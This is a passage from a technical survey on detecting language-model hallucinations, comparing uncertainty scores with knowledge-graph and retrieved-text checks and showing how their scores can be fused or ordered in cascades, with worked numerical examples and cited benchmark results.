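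The Momsen error arises partly because the prompt requires the verifier to treat anything the passages don't mention as a hallucination, with no option to reply "not found". A check with that third verdict could have marked both cases as lacking evidence. Searching with the answer as well as the question is a partial remedy, since it raised AUROC in only 15 of 24 comparisons.

The examples of uncertainty methods failing are false alarms. The methods wrongly flagged a correct answer that the Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, and another that John Ford directed *Stagecoach*. Both answers added details that a model could have chosen and phrased in many ways. The methods correctly accepted "There are 50 states in the United States", which has few natural wordings.

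These examples show how each kind of detector works, but none applies both to the same answer. So they include no case where an uncertainty score makes up for a failed search, or where retrieved text shows that a high uncertainty score was a false alarm. They also include no confident error that a source contradicts, although catching such errors is the strongest reason to add outside evidence.

### From retrieved text to graphs

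Some of this should carry over to knowledge graphs. The uncertainty score doesn't depend on the source of evidence used afterwards, and any correct outside source can contradict a falsehood that the model repeats. A graph also has the same weakness as a search engine when it has nothing on the subject. But a graph should be easier to combine with an uncertainty estimate in one respect, because an empty query result clearly shows that the check has no evidence. A search engine nearly always returns something, so the verifier has to decide whether it is relevant.

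Other parts may not carry over:

- **Coverage.** Graphs lack many details that Wikipedia articles contain, so more claims would move to the right-hand column of the table, where the uncertainty estimate has to work alone.
- **Matching.** The text checks failed when a keyword search missed the right passage. A matching error in a graph check can produce a false contradiction instead of no evidence.
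- **Training.** The BERT checks learned from labelled answers and could see the question, so they may partly have learned which questions models get wrong. A simple look-up has no such help, and its errors may be different.
- **The graph's own rules.** Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, tested checks based on a graph's ontology, its formal description of which kinds of entities and relations can go together. On real answers from AI agents querying UniProt, a graph about proteins, flags from the official ontology were barely more precise than random ones. These checks test whether a query fits the rules, not whether a fact is true, but graph checks that rely on such rules could inherit their false alarms.

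The quality of the evidence may also vary more with the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of language models from their knowledge of facts, reports errors found in an audit of 557 questions about obscure Wikidata entries. Wikidata still placed the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, in Los Gatos, although the company had moved to San Jose in 2019. Wikidata also named a bronze foundry as the creator of Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*. Reliability depended on the type of fact, and every river mouth checked was correct.

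A model is probably least sure about subjects that appear rarely in its training data, and a public graph tends to have the fewest triples about the same subjects. Claims would then cluster in two cells of the table, one where the model is sure and the graph covers the claim, and one where the model is unsure and the graph doesn't cover it. This would limit the number of errors that both detectors miss, but leave fewer claims on which they could check each other.

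### The nearest experiments with graphs and in medicine

The closest graph experiments test a narrower task, in which a model picks its answer from a graph. Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, trained a detector on the part of the graph that the model had used and compared it with a version of SelfCheckGPT on the same answers. These are the F1 scores, with ten samples for SelfCheckGPT:

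| Detector | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG (Polish) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Flagging every answer or none, whichever suits the validation data | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The gap on WebQSP suggests that the graph holds information that sampling doesn't provide. But the comparison doesn't show whether the two detectors made different mistakes. On the other two datasets, sampling performed close to the trivial strategy. KG-Guard is a classifier trained to recognise typical patterns around wrong answers, so its results may not apply to detectors that look up facts in the graph.

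*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) compares uncertainty scores with a purpose-built detector called LUCID, again on answers drawn from graphs. On GrailQA, AUROC was 0.761 for perplexity and 0.796 for LUCID. These are also overall scores, so they don't show whether the two detectors fail on the same answers.

In medicine, CHECK combines a token-probability classifier with a database of written clinical-trial summaries, not a graph. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials. When the model saw only a trial's title, the database check labelled 38% of its answers factual and 31% hallucinated. The database neither supported nor contradicted another 29%.

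CHECK sends conflicts between its two detectors to a person. If the database contradicts an answer that the classifier accepts, the model may have learned a falsehood. If the database supports an answer that the classifier flags, the reasoning may be faulty. Counts of these conflicts would be valuable, but they would not show how independent the detectors are, because the classifier was trained on labels from the database check and may have learned to repeat that check's mistakes.

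Among the answers that the database couldn't settle, people reviewed the ten that the classifier rated most likely to be hallucinated and the ten it rated least likely. They agreed with the classifier on 19 of the 20, as the top-right cell of the table predicts. This is the most useful result, but 20 answers from the two extremes don't show how well the classifier does on the hundreds in between.

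### The missing experiment

A direct test would score the same free-text claims with an uncertainty estimate and a graph look-up, then count how often each is right where the other is wrong. It would need five steps:

1. Have current models write answers about both famous and obscure subjects, and split them into atomic claims. The claims shouldn't come from the graph, which would guarantee that it covers them.
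2. Have people label each claim using sources other than the graph. Otherwise, an error in the graph would count as a success for the check.
3. Score every claim with several uncertainty methods, a graph look-up that can return "not found", and a check against retrieved text for comparison.
4. Set the thresholds on separate data, then report all combinations of verdicts for true and false claims separately, along with κ for each pair of detectors.
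5. Record whether each "not found" came from a missing triple or a failed match, because better software can fix only the second.

If both detectors missed the same 10% of false claims, a sample of about 400 false claims would be enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points. If one claim in five is false, the test would need only about 2,000 labelled claims.

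## How are scores from different detectors merged?

Score fusion merges the outputs of several detectors into one number, so a system needs only one threshold. The simplest rules need no labelled data, while others use labelled examples to set each detector's weight. Most tests of fusion merge several uncertainty estimates without adding outside facts. UniFact, the main test that adds them, uses retrieved text rather than a knowledge graph.

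### Why raw scores can't be added

Suppose we run four detectors on the same claim. Perplexity starts at 1 and has no upper limit. Semantic entropy over ten answers ranges from 0 to 2.30 nats. P(True) ranges from 0 to 1 and, unlike the other two, is higher when the answer looks right. The graph check returns a label. Adding the first three numbers would let perplexity dominate the total and count a high P(True) as a sign of error.

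Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, solve the problems of scale and direction by converting every score to a confidence between 0 and 1. For semantic entropy (SE) over an original answer and m further samples, they use

confidence = 1 − SE / ln(m + 1)

Ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1 had a semantic entropy of 0.80, which gives 1 − 0.80/2.30 = 0.65.

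A score has to be calibrated on labelled answers before it can be read as a probability, so an uncalibrated score of 0.65 doesn't mean a 65% chance of being right. One simple method rounds error scores to a grid and replaces each value with the error rate observed at that value. If 40% of the claims with a score near 0.7 are wrong, 0.7 becomes 0.4.

A detector can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated on every topic. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) compares questions about the capitals of US states with requests for citations to theorems in functional analysis. Suppose a detector gives every answer a 30% chance of being wrong, while the model gets 5% of the capitals and 55% of the citations wrong. With equal numbers of each, the overall error rate is 30%, so the detector is calibrated on average even though it greatly overestimates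 the risk of error for capitals and underestimates it for citations.

The proposed remedy, multicalibration, sorts the questions into overlapping groups, either by clustering their embeddings or by having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The algorithm then finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, corrects it, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. Small groups contain few labelled answers, so the method can fit noise.

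Even the direction of a score needs checking. In tests by Su and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.29 for Llama on PopQA, which means that wrong answers usually got a higher P(True) than correct ones.

### Flagging if either fires, or only if both do

The crudest rules avoid the problem of scale by giving each detector its own threshold and combining the verdicts. An invented example shows what they do. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong, and the detectors behave like this:

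| Result | Share of wrong claims | Share of correct claims | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High uncertainty | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Low uncertainty | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Graph contradicts the claim | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| Not found | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Graph supports the claim | 10% | 48% | 0.21 |

If the two detectors' results are independent among the wrong claims, and also among the correct ones, the rules give:

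| Rule | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High uncertainty | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Graph contradiction | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| Either | 144 | 173 | 45% |
| Both | 36 | 3 | 92% |

The "either" rule catches 24 more errors than uncertainty alone but raises 13 more false alarms. All 24 errors had low uncertainty. The "both" rule is precise but misses all of them because it requires high uncertainty.

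The "either" rule also flags 89 claims that the graph supports, only because the model was unsure. Of these, 77 are correct. Leaving all 89 unflagged would raise precision from 45% to 58% but miss 12 errors.

### Multiplying the odds

A better rule uses the strength of each result. The ratios in the first table say how much more common a result is among wrong claims than among correct ones. Multiplying the odds of error by these ratios gives the new odds:

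odds of error = (starting odds) × (ratio for uncertainty) × (ratio for the graph verdict)

The base rate of error is 20%, so the starting odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If the model is unsure and the graph contradicts the claim, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 15 = 11.25. Dividing by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 11.25/12.25, or 92%. The six combinations are:

| Chance of error | Contradicted | Not found | Supported |
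| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model unsure | 92% | 47% | 14% |
| Model sure | 65% | 13% | 3% |

A contradiction with the knowledge graph outweighs the model's confidence, so a confident error still scores 65%. When the graph has no information about the claim, the score depends almost entirely on the uncertainty estimate, and is 47% if the model is uncertain and 13% if it is confident.

"Not found" needs its own ratio. Scoring "supported" as 0, "contradicted" as 1 and "not found" as 0.5, then averaging this with the uncertainty score, would let an uninformative result change the merged score. If the graph had no entry for a claim, an uncertainty of 0.9 would drop to 0.7, and an uncertainty of 0.1 would rise to 0.3.

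Working with odds doesn't remove the problem if "not found" is still scored halfway between the other two verdicts. The midpoint of 15 and 0.21 on a logarithmic scale is 1.77. Using that instead of 1.2 raises the probability of hallucination from 47% to 57% for claims the model was unsure of, and from 13% to 18% for claims it was sure of. A system that flags anything above 50% would now flag every claim that the model was unsure of and the graph didn't cover. A check that can distinguish a missing triple from a failed name match could give each its own ratio.

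### What correlated detectors do to the result

The multiplication assumes that the two detectors' results are independent, given whether the claim is wrong. Detectors that draw on the same signal violate this assumption, so the calculation counts their shared evidence twice.

In the example, suppose a system adds a second uncertainty estimate that always agrees with the first. The second estimate adds no information, but it changes the odds of error. For an unsure, "not found" claim, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 1.2 = 2.7, which raises the estimated chance of error from 47% to 73%. For a claim that the model is sure of and the graph contradicts, the odds become 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.94, which lowers the estimated chance of error from 65% to 48%, so the duplicate weakens the effect of the graph's evidence against confident errors.

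Real estimators overlap less than this, but the leading ones can still have rank correlations of 0.78 or more. A graph verdict and an uncertainty score may also be correlated, since obscure subjects tend both to raise the model's uncertainty and to be missing from the graph. If obscurity explains the whole ratio of 1.2, "not found" adds nothing once the uncertainty is known, and the 47% should be 43%. This four-point error is much smaller than the error from counting two similar uncertainty scores separately.

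### Learning the weights

A weighted average multiplies each detector's score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Tuning the weights on labelled answers, so that the average ranks errors as well as possible, can give the better detector more influence. But each detector gets only one weight, so the result still depends on the number assigned to "not found".

Logistic regression adds up evidence on the scale of log-odds, where multiplying odds becomes addition. Each verdict can have its own yes-or-no variable, with "supported" as the starting point. For the invented example, the formula is

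log-odds of error = −3.65 + 1.79 × (unsure) + 1.75 × (not found) + 4.28 × (contradicted)

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A claim that the model makes with high confidence but the graph contradicts scores −3.65 + 4.28 = 0.63, which converts to 65%, as before.

When the software fits the weights to data, it fits them together. Two identical uncertainty scores would then share the weight that one would have had alone, so they would not be counted twice. Plain logistic regression still assumes that a contradiction with the knowledge graph adds the same amount whether or not the language model is sure. If that is false, the formula needs an extra term for the combination of contradiction and uncertainty.

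Valentin and colleagues used this approach in 2024. They first calibrated each score within groups of similar questions and answers, then ran a logistic regression on the log-odds of the calibrated scores. Their scores included inverse perplexity, several versions of P(True), an entailment model and, on TriviaQA only, three sampling methods. Mistral 7B computed the scores that needed a language model. Some scores compared the output with the supplied text on FEVER (a set of claims paired with source documents) and HaluEval (summaries of documents), but none used a knowledge graph.

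| Accuracy | TriviaQA | HaluEval | BIG-bench | FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single score | 80.1% | 69.4% | 64.2% | 93.1% |
| All scores combined | 85.9% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Best combination within two model calls | 75.2% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 93.3% |
| Best combination within five model calls | 80.1% | 70.8% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The combination always had the highest accuracy, but the gain exceeded two percentage points only on TriviaQA, the one dataset where it could add sampling to the other methods. The sampling scores correlated strongly with one another, as did P(True) and its close variants, so combining the two groups probably added more new information than including another score from either group. On BIG-bench, a mixed collection of tasks, combining the scores raised accuracy but lowered F1 from 0.647 to 0.597.

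The last two rows of the table come from Valentin and colleagues, who counted the language-model calls each score needs and searched for the set of scores with the lowest error within a limit on calls. Ten scores allow only 1,023 combinations, and trying all of them took 1.8 seconds. On TriviaQA, the selected set matched the accuracy of ten-sample SelfCheckGPT with five calls. In a separate test on answers from Mixtral, a larger model, SelfCheckGPT and P(True) together did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. A system can therefore save many samples by adding a different kind of score that needs few calls.

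Bouchard and Chauhan tested a tuned weighted average on four models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The average combined scores from sampling methods, token probabilities where available, and language models acting as judges. It beat the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1. The judges were given no documents, though a judge from another company may contain facts that the answering model lacks.

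No single kind of score could have replaced the average. The best single score came from a sampling method in 11 of the 24 AUROC comparisons, from a judge in eight and from token probabilities in five. On two multiple-choice sets, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated its answer in at least 99% of samples, so the sampling methods had almost no disagreement to measure.

*The DECK Taxonomy* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. It sorts hallucinations by whether the samples agree and whether the token probabilities are high, and finds that a different mix of detectors catches each of the four resulting types.

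The strongest evidence for learned combinations comes from Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers. None of the detectors had access to external sources. For long answers, the method scored each atomic claim separately.

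A learned combination had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings. On the 20 settings with short answers, the average gain was about 0.03. Both sides of the comparison benefit a little from selection, since the researchers picked the best single score on the test data and reported the best of four ways of combining scores. The best combination also had the lowest calibration error in 29 settings, and its error never exceeded 0.06.

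Variety among the scores mattered more than their number. Combinations of text-based scores beat the best single text-based score in 19 of 20 settings, while combinations of six measures computed from the token probabilities of one answer did so in only 11.

Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best balance. Random forests, which average many decision trees, sometimes scored slightly higher but needed more labels. The weighted average performed well on most datasets but scored lower on one set of mathematics problems, with 0.80 to 0.86 compared with a random forest's 0.90 on both Gemini models.

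### Multiplying token doubt by disagreement

CoCoA, from Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, needs no labels. It joins token confidence with agreement in meaning by multiplying two forms of uncertainty:

CoCoA = (token uncertainty of the answer) × (average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples)

Suppose an answer has an average negative log-probability of 0.324, and five samples have similarities to it of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The average similarity is 0.6, so the dissimilarity is 0.4 and the score is 0.324 × 0.4 = 0.13. If all the samples had agreed with the answer, the score would be 0.

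Unlike semantic entropy, this combined score measures doubt about the answer the user sees. Vashurin and colleagues tested it on question answering, translation and summarisation, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Multiplying each of three token measures by disagreement improved the average result in 26 of 27 combinations of measure, model and task. With perplexity as the token measure, the prediction–rejection ratio on question answering rose from 0.53 to 0.57 for Llama, from 0.59 to 0.61 for Mistral and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Falcon. The researchers found multiplying the two uncertainties more reliable than adding them.

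However, a fixed formula can't adapt to the task. Chauhan and colleagues tested CoCoA as one of their single scores, and it never ranked first.

Multiplying scores is also the wrong way to bring in a knowledge graph, because any factor near zero makes the whole product small. If the model repeats a false birth date with high probability, its uncertainty score might be 0.02, and multiplying that by a graph contradiction score of 1 leaves 0.02. Multiplying odds avoids this problem because a strong contradiction can raise the odds well above their starting value.

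### Averaging with retrieved text

Su and colleagues used outside evidence in UniFact. They put the detectors' scores on a common scale, aligned them so that a higher score always had the same meaning, and averaged them with equal weights. They fixed the weights in advance to show that the method works without tuning.

One combination averages the scores from length-normalised entropy (LNPE) and LLM-QA, in which Qwen2.5 32B compares the answer with retrieved Wikipedia passages. For Llama on NQ-Open, the averaged score had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.754 for LLM-QA alone and 0.737 for LNPE alone. On PopQA, the averaged score's AUROC was 0.539, below the 0.585 of LNPE alone, because LLM-QA did no better than guessing (0.487).

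The table covers all four pairs over the 12 combinations of model and question set. The BERT checks search with the question alone (BERT-Q) or with the question and answer (BERT-QA). EUBHD estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, and MIND is a classifier trained on hidden states. The last two columns compare each average with the better of its two components on that test.

| Pair | Evidence check, mean AUROC | Uncertainty method, mean AUROC | Average of the two, mean AUROC | Wins | Losses |
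| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-QA and LNPE | 0.651 | 0.688 | 0.716 | 6 | 5 |
| BERT-Q and LNPE | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.735 | 8 | 4 |
| BERT-Q and EUBHD | 0.685 | 0.652 | 0.715 | 7 | 5 |
| BERT-QA and MIND | 0.690 | 0.647 | 0.692 | 5 | 7 |

In total, averaging beat the better component in 26 of 48 cases, lost in 21 and tied in one, which involved the first pair. Su and colleagues write that hybrid methods "consistently and significantly outperform all individual approaches", which is too strong for these averages, since no pair beat every individual detector on more than five of the 12 tests. The claim has more support if the best of the four pairs is chosen for each test, which beats every individual detector on ten of them, but a user would need labels to make that choice.

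Averaging is still a sensible hedge for someone who must choose a method before seeing the labels and so doesn't know which component will do better. For each pair, the averaged score's mean AUROC across cases was at least as high as either component's. The average fell below both components in only one of 48 cases, where all three were close to chance.

Equal weights worked best for detectors of similar quality. When two detectors' AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other, averaging their scores beat both detectors in 13 of 17 cases, compared with 13 of 31 when the gap was larger. Learned weights should help when the gap is larger, but UniFact doesn't test them. Averaging also requires a score from the evidence check even when the search finds nothing useful, so it has the same problem as scoring "not found" as 0.5.

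### How many labels, and for how long?

Every learned rule needs answers labelled as right or wrong. Chauhan and colleagues saw gains from as few as 100 labelled answers. Weighted averages usually stopped improving at 100 to 200, logistic regression at 200 to 300, and the tree-based methods later. Valentin and colleagues used far more, fitting their method on 80% of each dataset, or about 14,000 answers for TriviaQA.

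A graph check will probably need more than 100 labelled claims, because contradictions are rare. In the invented example, the graph contradicts 7.6% of the claims. A hundred labelled claims would include about six contradicted errors and one or two correct claims that the graph contradicts by mistake. The ratio of 15 would depend on those one or two, so a single extra false contradiction could nearly halve it. A thousand labelled claims would include about 60 contradicted errors and 16 false contradictions. Labelling every contradicted claim and only a sample of the rest would save work, provided the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

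As in any test of a graph check, the labels must come from a source other than the graph.

Learned weights transfer between similar datasets. Chauhan and colleagues trained combinations on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a second set of mathematics problems. The transferred combination beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, and its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combination trained on the target dataset. They didn't test transfer from mathematics to factual questions or from one model to another.

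Changing the model could do much more damage. On SimpleQA, the best score based on the token probabilities of one answer had an AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-4o but 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A combination that learned to give token probabilities a large weight on GPT-4o would keep that weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where they are nearly useless. Probes trained on hidden states may have the same problem. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) note in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* that earlier studies disagree about how well such probes work on new data, partly because they tested them in very different ways.

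A formula also goes out of date when the model's overall error rate changes. In the invented example, if a better model gets only 5% of its claims wrong and the ratios stay the same, the chance of error for a low-uncertainty claim that the graph contradicts falls from 65% to 28%. Correcting the formula requires only a new base rate, which can be estimated from a small random sample of labelled claims.

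If the graph becomes outdated, the ratios change. Suppose the facts have changed and the graph now contradicts 6% of correct claims instead of 2%. The ratio for a contradiction drops from 15 to 5, and the chance of error in the same cell falls from 65% to 38%, but the old formula still gives 65%. Expanding the graph also changes the ratios, because the claims that remain "not found" will be more obscure than before. The weights therefore need rechecking against labelled claims whenever the model, the graph or the software that matches claims to it changes.

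## Which check should come first?

Score fusion runs every detector on every claim. A cascade saves work by using the first detector's result to decide whether to run the second. A knowledge-graph check and an uncertainty estimate can run in either order. A source-first cascade looks up every claim in the graph and uses the uncertainty estimate only where the graph returns "not found". An uncertainty-first cascade scores every claim for uncertainty and looks up only the doubtful ones.

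Checking claims against the knowledge graph first catches more errors if the graph is accurate, because it also covers claims that the model is sure of. Checking uncertainty first needs far fewer look-ups, but it can't catch errors that the model is confident about.

### One example in both orders

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. It is sure of 60 of the false claims and unsure of 160 of the true ones. The graph settles half of each group and never makes a mistake:

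| Group | Claims | Settled by the graph | Not found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, model unsure | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| False, model sure | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| True, model unsure | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| True, model sure | 640 | 320 | 320 |

The source-first order looks up all 1,000 claims in the graph, which contradicts 100 false ones and supports 400 true ones. Among the 500 that remain, the uncertainty estimate flags 70 false claims and 80 true ones.

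When the uncertainty check comes first, the system looks up only the 300 doubtful claims. The graph contradicts 70 of them and supports 80, and the system leaves the other 150 flagged.

| | Uncertainty alone | Uncertainty-first | Source-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look-ups | 0 | 300 | 1,000 |
| False claims caught | 140 | 140 | 170 |
| False alarms | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Precision | 47% | 64% | 68% |

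The 300 look-ups in the uncertainty-first cascade remove 80 false alarms but catch no extra errors, because every false claim that the graph contradicts in this cascade was already flagged. The 700 extra look-ups in the source-first cascade catch 30 more errors, or about one for every 23 look-ups.

A better graph would widen the gap. If the graph settled every claim, neither cascade would have false alarms. Source-first would catch all 200 errors, while uncertainty-first would still catch 140 because it never sends the other 60 to the graph.

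A less accurate graph would narrow source-first's advantage. Suppose the graph wrongly contradicts 2% of true claims, perhaps because the software matched a name to the wrong person. Source-first would then raise about 13 more false alarms than uncertainty-first, because it also looks up the claims that the model was sure of, 640 of which are true. At an error rate of 5%, these extra look-ups would raise 32 false alarms and catch 30 errors. KEA Explain passed only about one in twenty accurate sentences in its test against Wikidata, so a check like that shouldn't come first.

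### How many errors look confident?

The difference between the two orders depends mainly on what share of its errors the model makes with confidence. In the example, that share is 30%. When frontier models answered questions with buried evidence, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with high stated confidence. At that share, an uncertainty-first cascade would catch 56 of the example's 200 errors, compared with 128 for a source-first cascade.

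Disagreement between samples can be a particularly poor gate. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning, so a gate based on semantic entropy would detect no uncertainty, whether the answer was right or wrong. Token entropy still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance on those questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

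The problem varies a lot between models. In one comparison, the share of questions whose sampled answers all had the same meaning was 28.5% for Qwen3 14B, 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and 1% for both Mistral 7B and the base version of Qwen3 14B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Anyone planning to use sampling as a gate should first measure this share on their own model.

### UniFact's source-first pipeline

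Su and colleagues tested a source-first cascade in UniFact, using retrieved Wikipedia text instead of a graph. A language model compares each answer with the retrieved passages and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". The system accepts either of the first two verdicts, and uses length-normalised entropy when the verdict is "not enough information".

The table compares the pipeline's AUROC with that of the best of the 17 single methods on each test:

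| Test | Llama, pipeline | Llama, best single method | Qwen, pipeline | Qwen, best single method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, bridge | **0.703** | 0.699 | 0.496 | **0.721** |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, comparison | **0.818** | 0.781 | 0.724 | **0.745** |
| HotpotQA, comparison | **0.799** | 0.754 | 0.749 | **0.769** |
| NQ-Open | **0.788** | 0.763 | **0.757** | 0.747 |
| PopQA | 0.809 | **0.826** | 0.810 | **0.813** |
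| TriviaQA | **0.825** | 0.767 | **0.818** | 0.812 |

The pipeline outperforms the best single method on five of six tests with Llama but only two of six with Qwen. However, the best single method is chosen in hindsight for each test, and eight different methods rank first across the 12 combinations of test and model. A user who had to choose one method in advance would do worse. The best single method overall averages 0.690, compared with 0.758 for the pipeline.

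The pipeline also has a higher average score than an equally weighted combination of its two components, which averages 0.716. Most of that lead comes from PopQA. Without PopQA, the pipeline averages 0.748 and the equally weighted combination 0.735, and the pipeline scores higher on five of the remaining ten tests.

Some of the gain may come from letting the evidence check answer "not enough information" in the pipeline, rather than from the order of the checks. When Su and colleagues tested the evidence check on its own, it had to reach a verdict even when the search found nothing relevant. On PopQA with Llama, the pipeline scored 0.809, while the better of its two components scored 0.585 on its own. The extra option could explain much of that difference. Su and colleagues didn't test a version that checks uncertainty first, so UniFact can't show which order is better.

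### Looking up only the doubtful claims

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) presents PCC, a fact-checking method that checks uncertainty first and uses web search. PCC computes two scores for each claim.

The first is certainty. The model judges the claim true or false, and the software adds up the probabilities of the tokens that express each verdict. Certainty is the difference between the two totals. However, if the two most likely tokens express the same verdict, certainty is set to 1, which can hide doubt. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, certainty is 1 even though "False" has almost a one-in-three chance.

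The second score is consistency. The model generates several explanations assuming the claim is true and several assuming it is false. An entailment model estimates how strongly the explanations in each pair contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction score. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital should mention Canberra under either assumption, so its explanations should agree.

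Thresholds on the two scores lead to three kinds of route:

| | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Certain** | Direct answer, no search | Targeted search on the point where the explanations conflict |
| **Uncertain** | Targeted search for the missing information | Deep search, with repeated rounds of queries and reading |

This is a better way to decide when to search the web than certainty alone, because a high-certainty claim still triggers a search if the model's explanations for it conflict. But an error with both high certainty and consistent explanations never triggers one, and a falsehood learned in training could easily have both.

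These are the F1 scores on false claims with GPT-4o. SciFact contains scientific claims, FELM contains claims written by language models, and the HoVER claims each require four linked pieces of evidence.

| Fact-checker | When it searches | SciFact | FELM | HoVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | For every claim | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FIRE | When stated confidence is low | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
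| PCC | When certainty or consistency is low | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The best evidence here for checking uncertainty first is that PCC beat SAFE, even though SAFE looks up everything. Unlike the graph in the example, a web search can return irrelevant or misleading text and turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Skipping the search avoids that risk. But the two systems also search in different ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of skipping. The SciFact and HoVER tests used only 187 and 190 claims, so a lead of three or four points could be chance.

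In a separate test, PCC scored higher than FIRE when both used the same search module. This shows that PCC's gate is better than stated confidence, but not that confident claims can safely go unchecked. Wang and colleagues don't report how many false claims took the direct route, or how many searches the method saved.

The calibration results are a reason for caution. PCC's combined score had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in all 15 pairs of model and dataset, but the error was still 0.13 to 0.33. Consistency alone was better calibrated than the combined score in nine of the 15 pairs.

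The evidence on how to search is also unclear. Targeted search beat deep search on all three datasets for claims that were certain but inconsistent. For uncertain but consistent claims, the paper's table shows targeted search doing better on SciFact and HoVER, but its text swaps the two methods' numbers.

Wang and colleagues list limitations including fixed thresholds, which may not suit other models, and the need for token probabilities. Their method therefore can't be used with some current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI's interface doesn't return these probabilities.

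A related method, *ProgRAG* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses an actual graph, but to answer questions rather than check claims. It splits a question into steps and retrieves triples at each one. The model picks an answer from them, and the software measures the model's uncertainty at the answer's first token. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system uses the highest-ranked triples to refine the answer. Otherwise it accepts the answer.

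With Gemma 2 9B, removing the uncertainty step lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 87.2% on WebQSP and from 73.7% to 68.5% on ComplexWebQuestions, which has harder questions. The system consults the graph at every step and uses uncertainty only to set how much weight the graph gets. The result therefore supports relying more on the graph when the model is unsure, but it doesn't show that the graph can be skipped when the model is sure.

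### Rare names as a warning sign

A cascade can also decide what to look up without using the model's confidence. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that confidence is too unreliable for this. In the paper's example, a model names the wrong film director with low uncertainty but has high uncertainty at "Il", a word it was copying from the question.

QuCo-RAG counts names in training text instead. It searches the 4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 2, a family of open models, and retrieves Wikipedia passages in two situations:

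1. **Before the model answers.** The software counts how often each entity in the question appears in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, it retrieves passages.
2. **After each sentence.** A small model extracts triples from the sentence. If the subject and object of any triple never appear within the same stretch of about 1,000 tokens, the software retrieves passages and the model rewrites the sentence.

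The table shows the share of answers from OLMo 2 13B that exactly matched the reference. ETC, which uses changes in token entropy, did best of the four methods that used the model's own signals.

| When the system retrieves | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 28.5% | 24.4% |
| Once for every question | 28.9% | 29.7% |
| When token entropy signals doubt (ETC) | 29.7% | 29.3% |
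| When names are rare or never appear together (QuCo-RAG) | 41.7% | 35.0% |

QuCo-RAG also writes its search queries differently, so the trigger may not explain the whole gain. A test on the 7B model gives a cleaner comparison, because the system used only the first check and searched with the original question. It answered 27.6% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions correctly with 0.76 retrievals per question, compared with 23.7% when retrieving for every question. Retrieving selectively can therefore be more accurate than always retrieving when the source is noisy, as the PCC results also suggest.

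Counts from one model's training text also work for other models, probably because large training sets overlap. Using counts from OLMo's training text, QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's score on 2WikiMultihopQA to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative.

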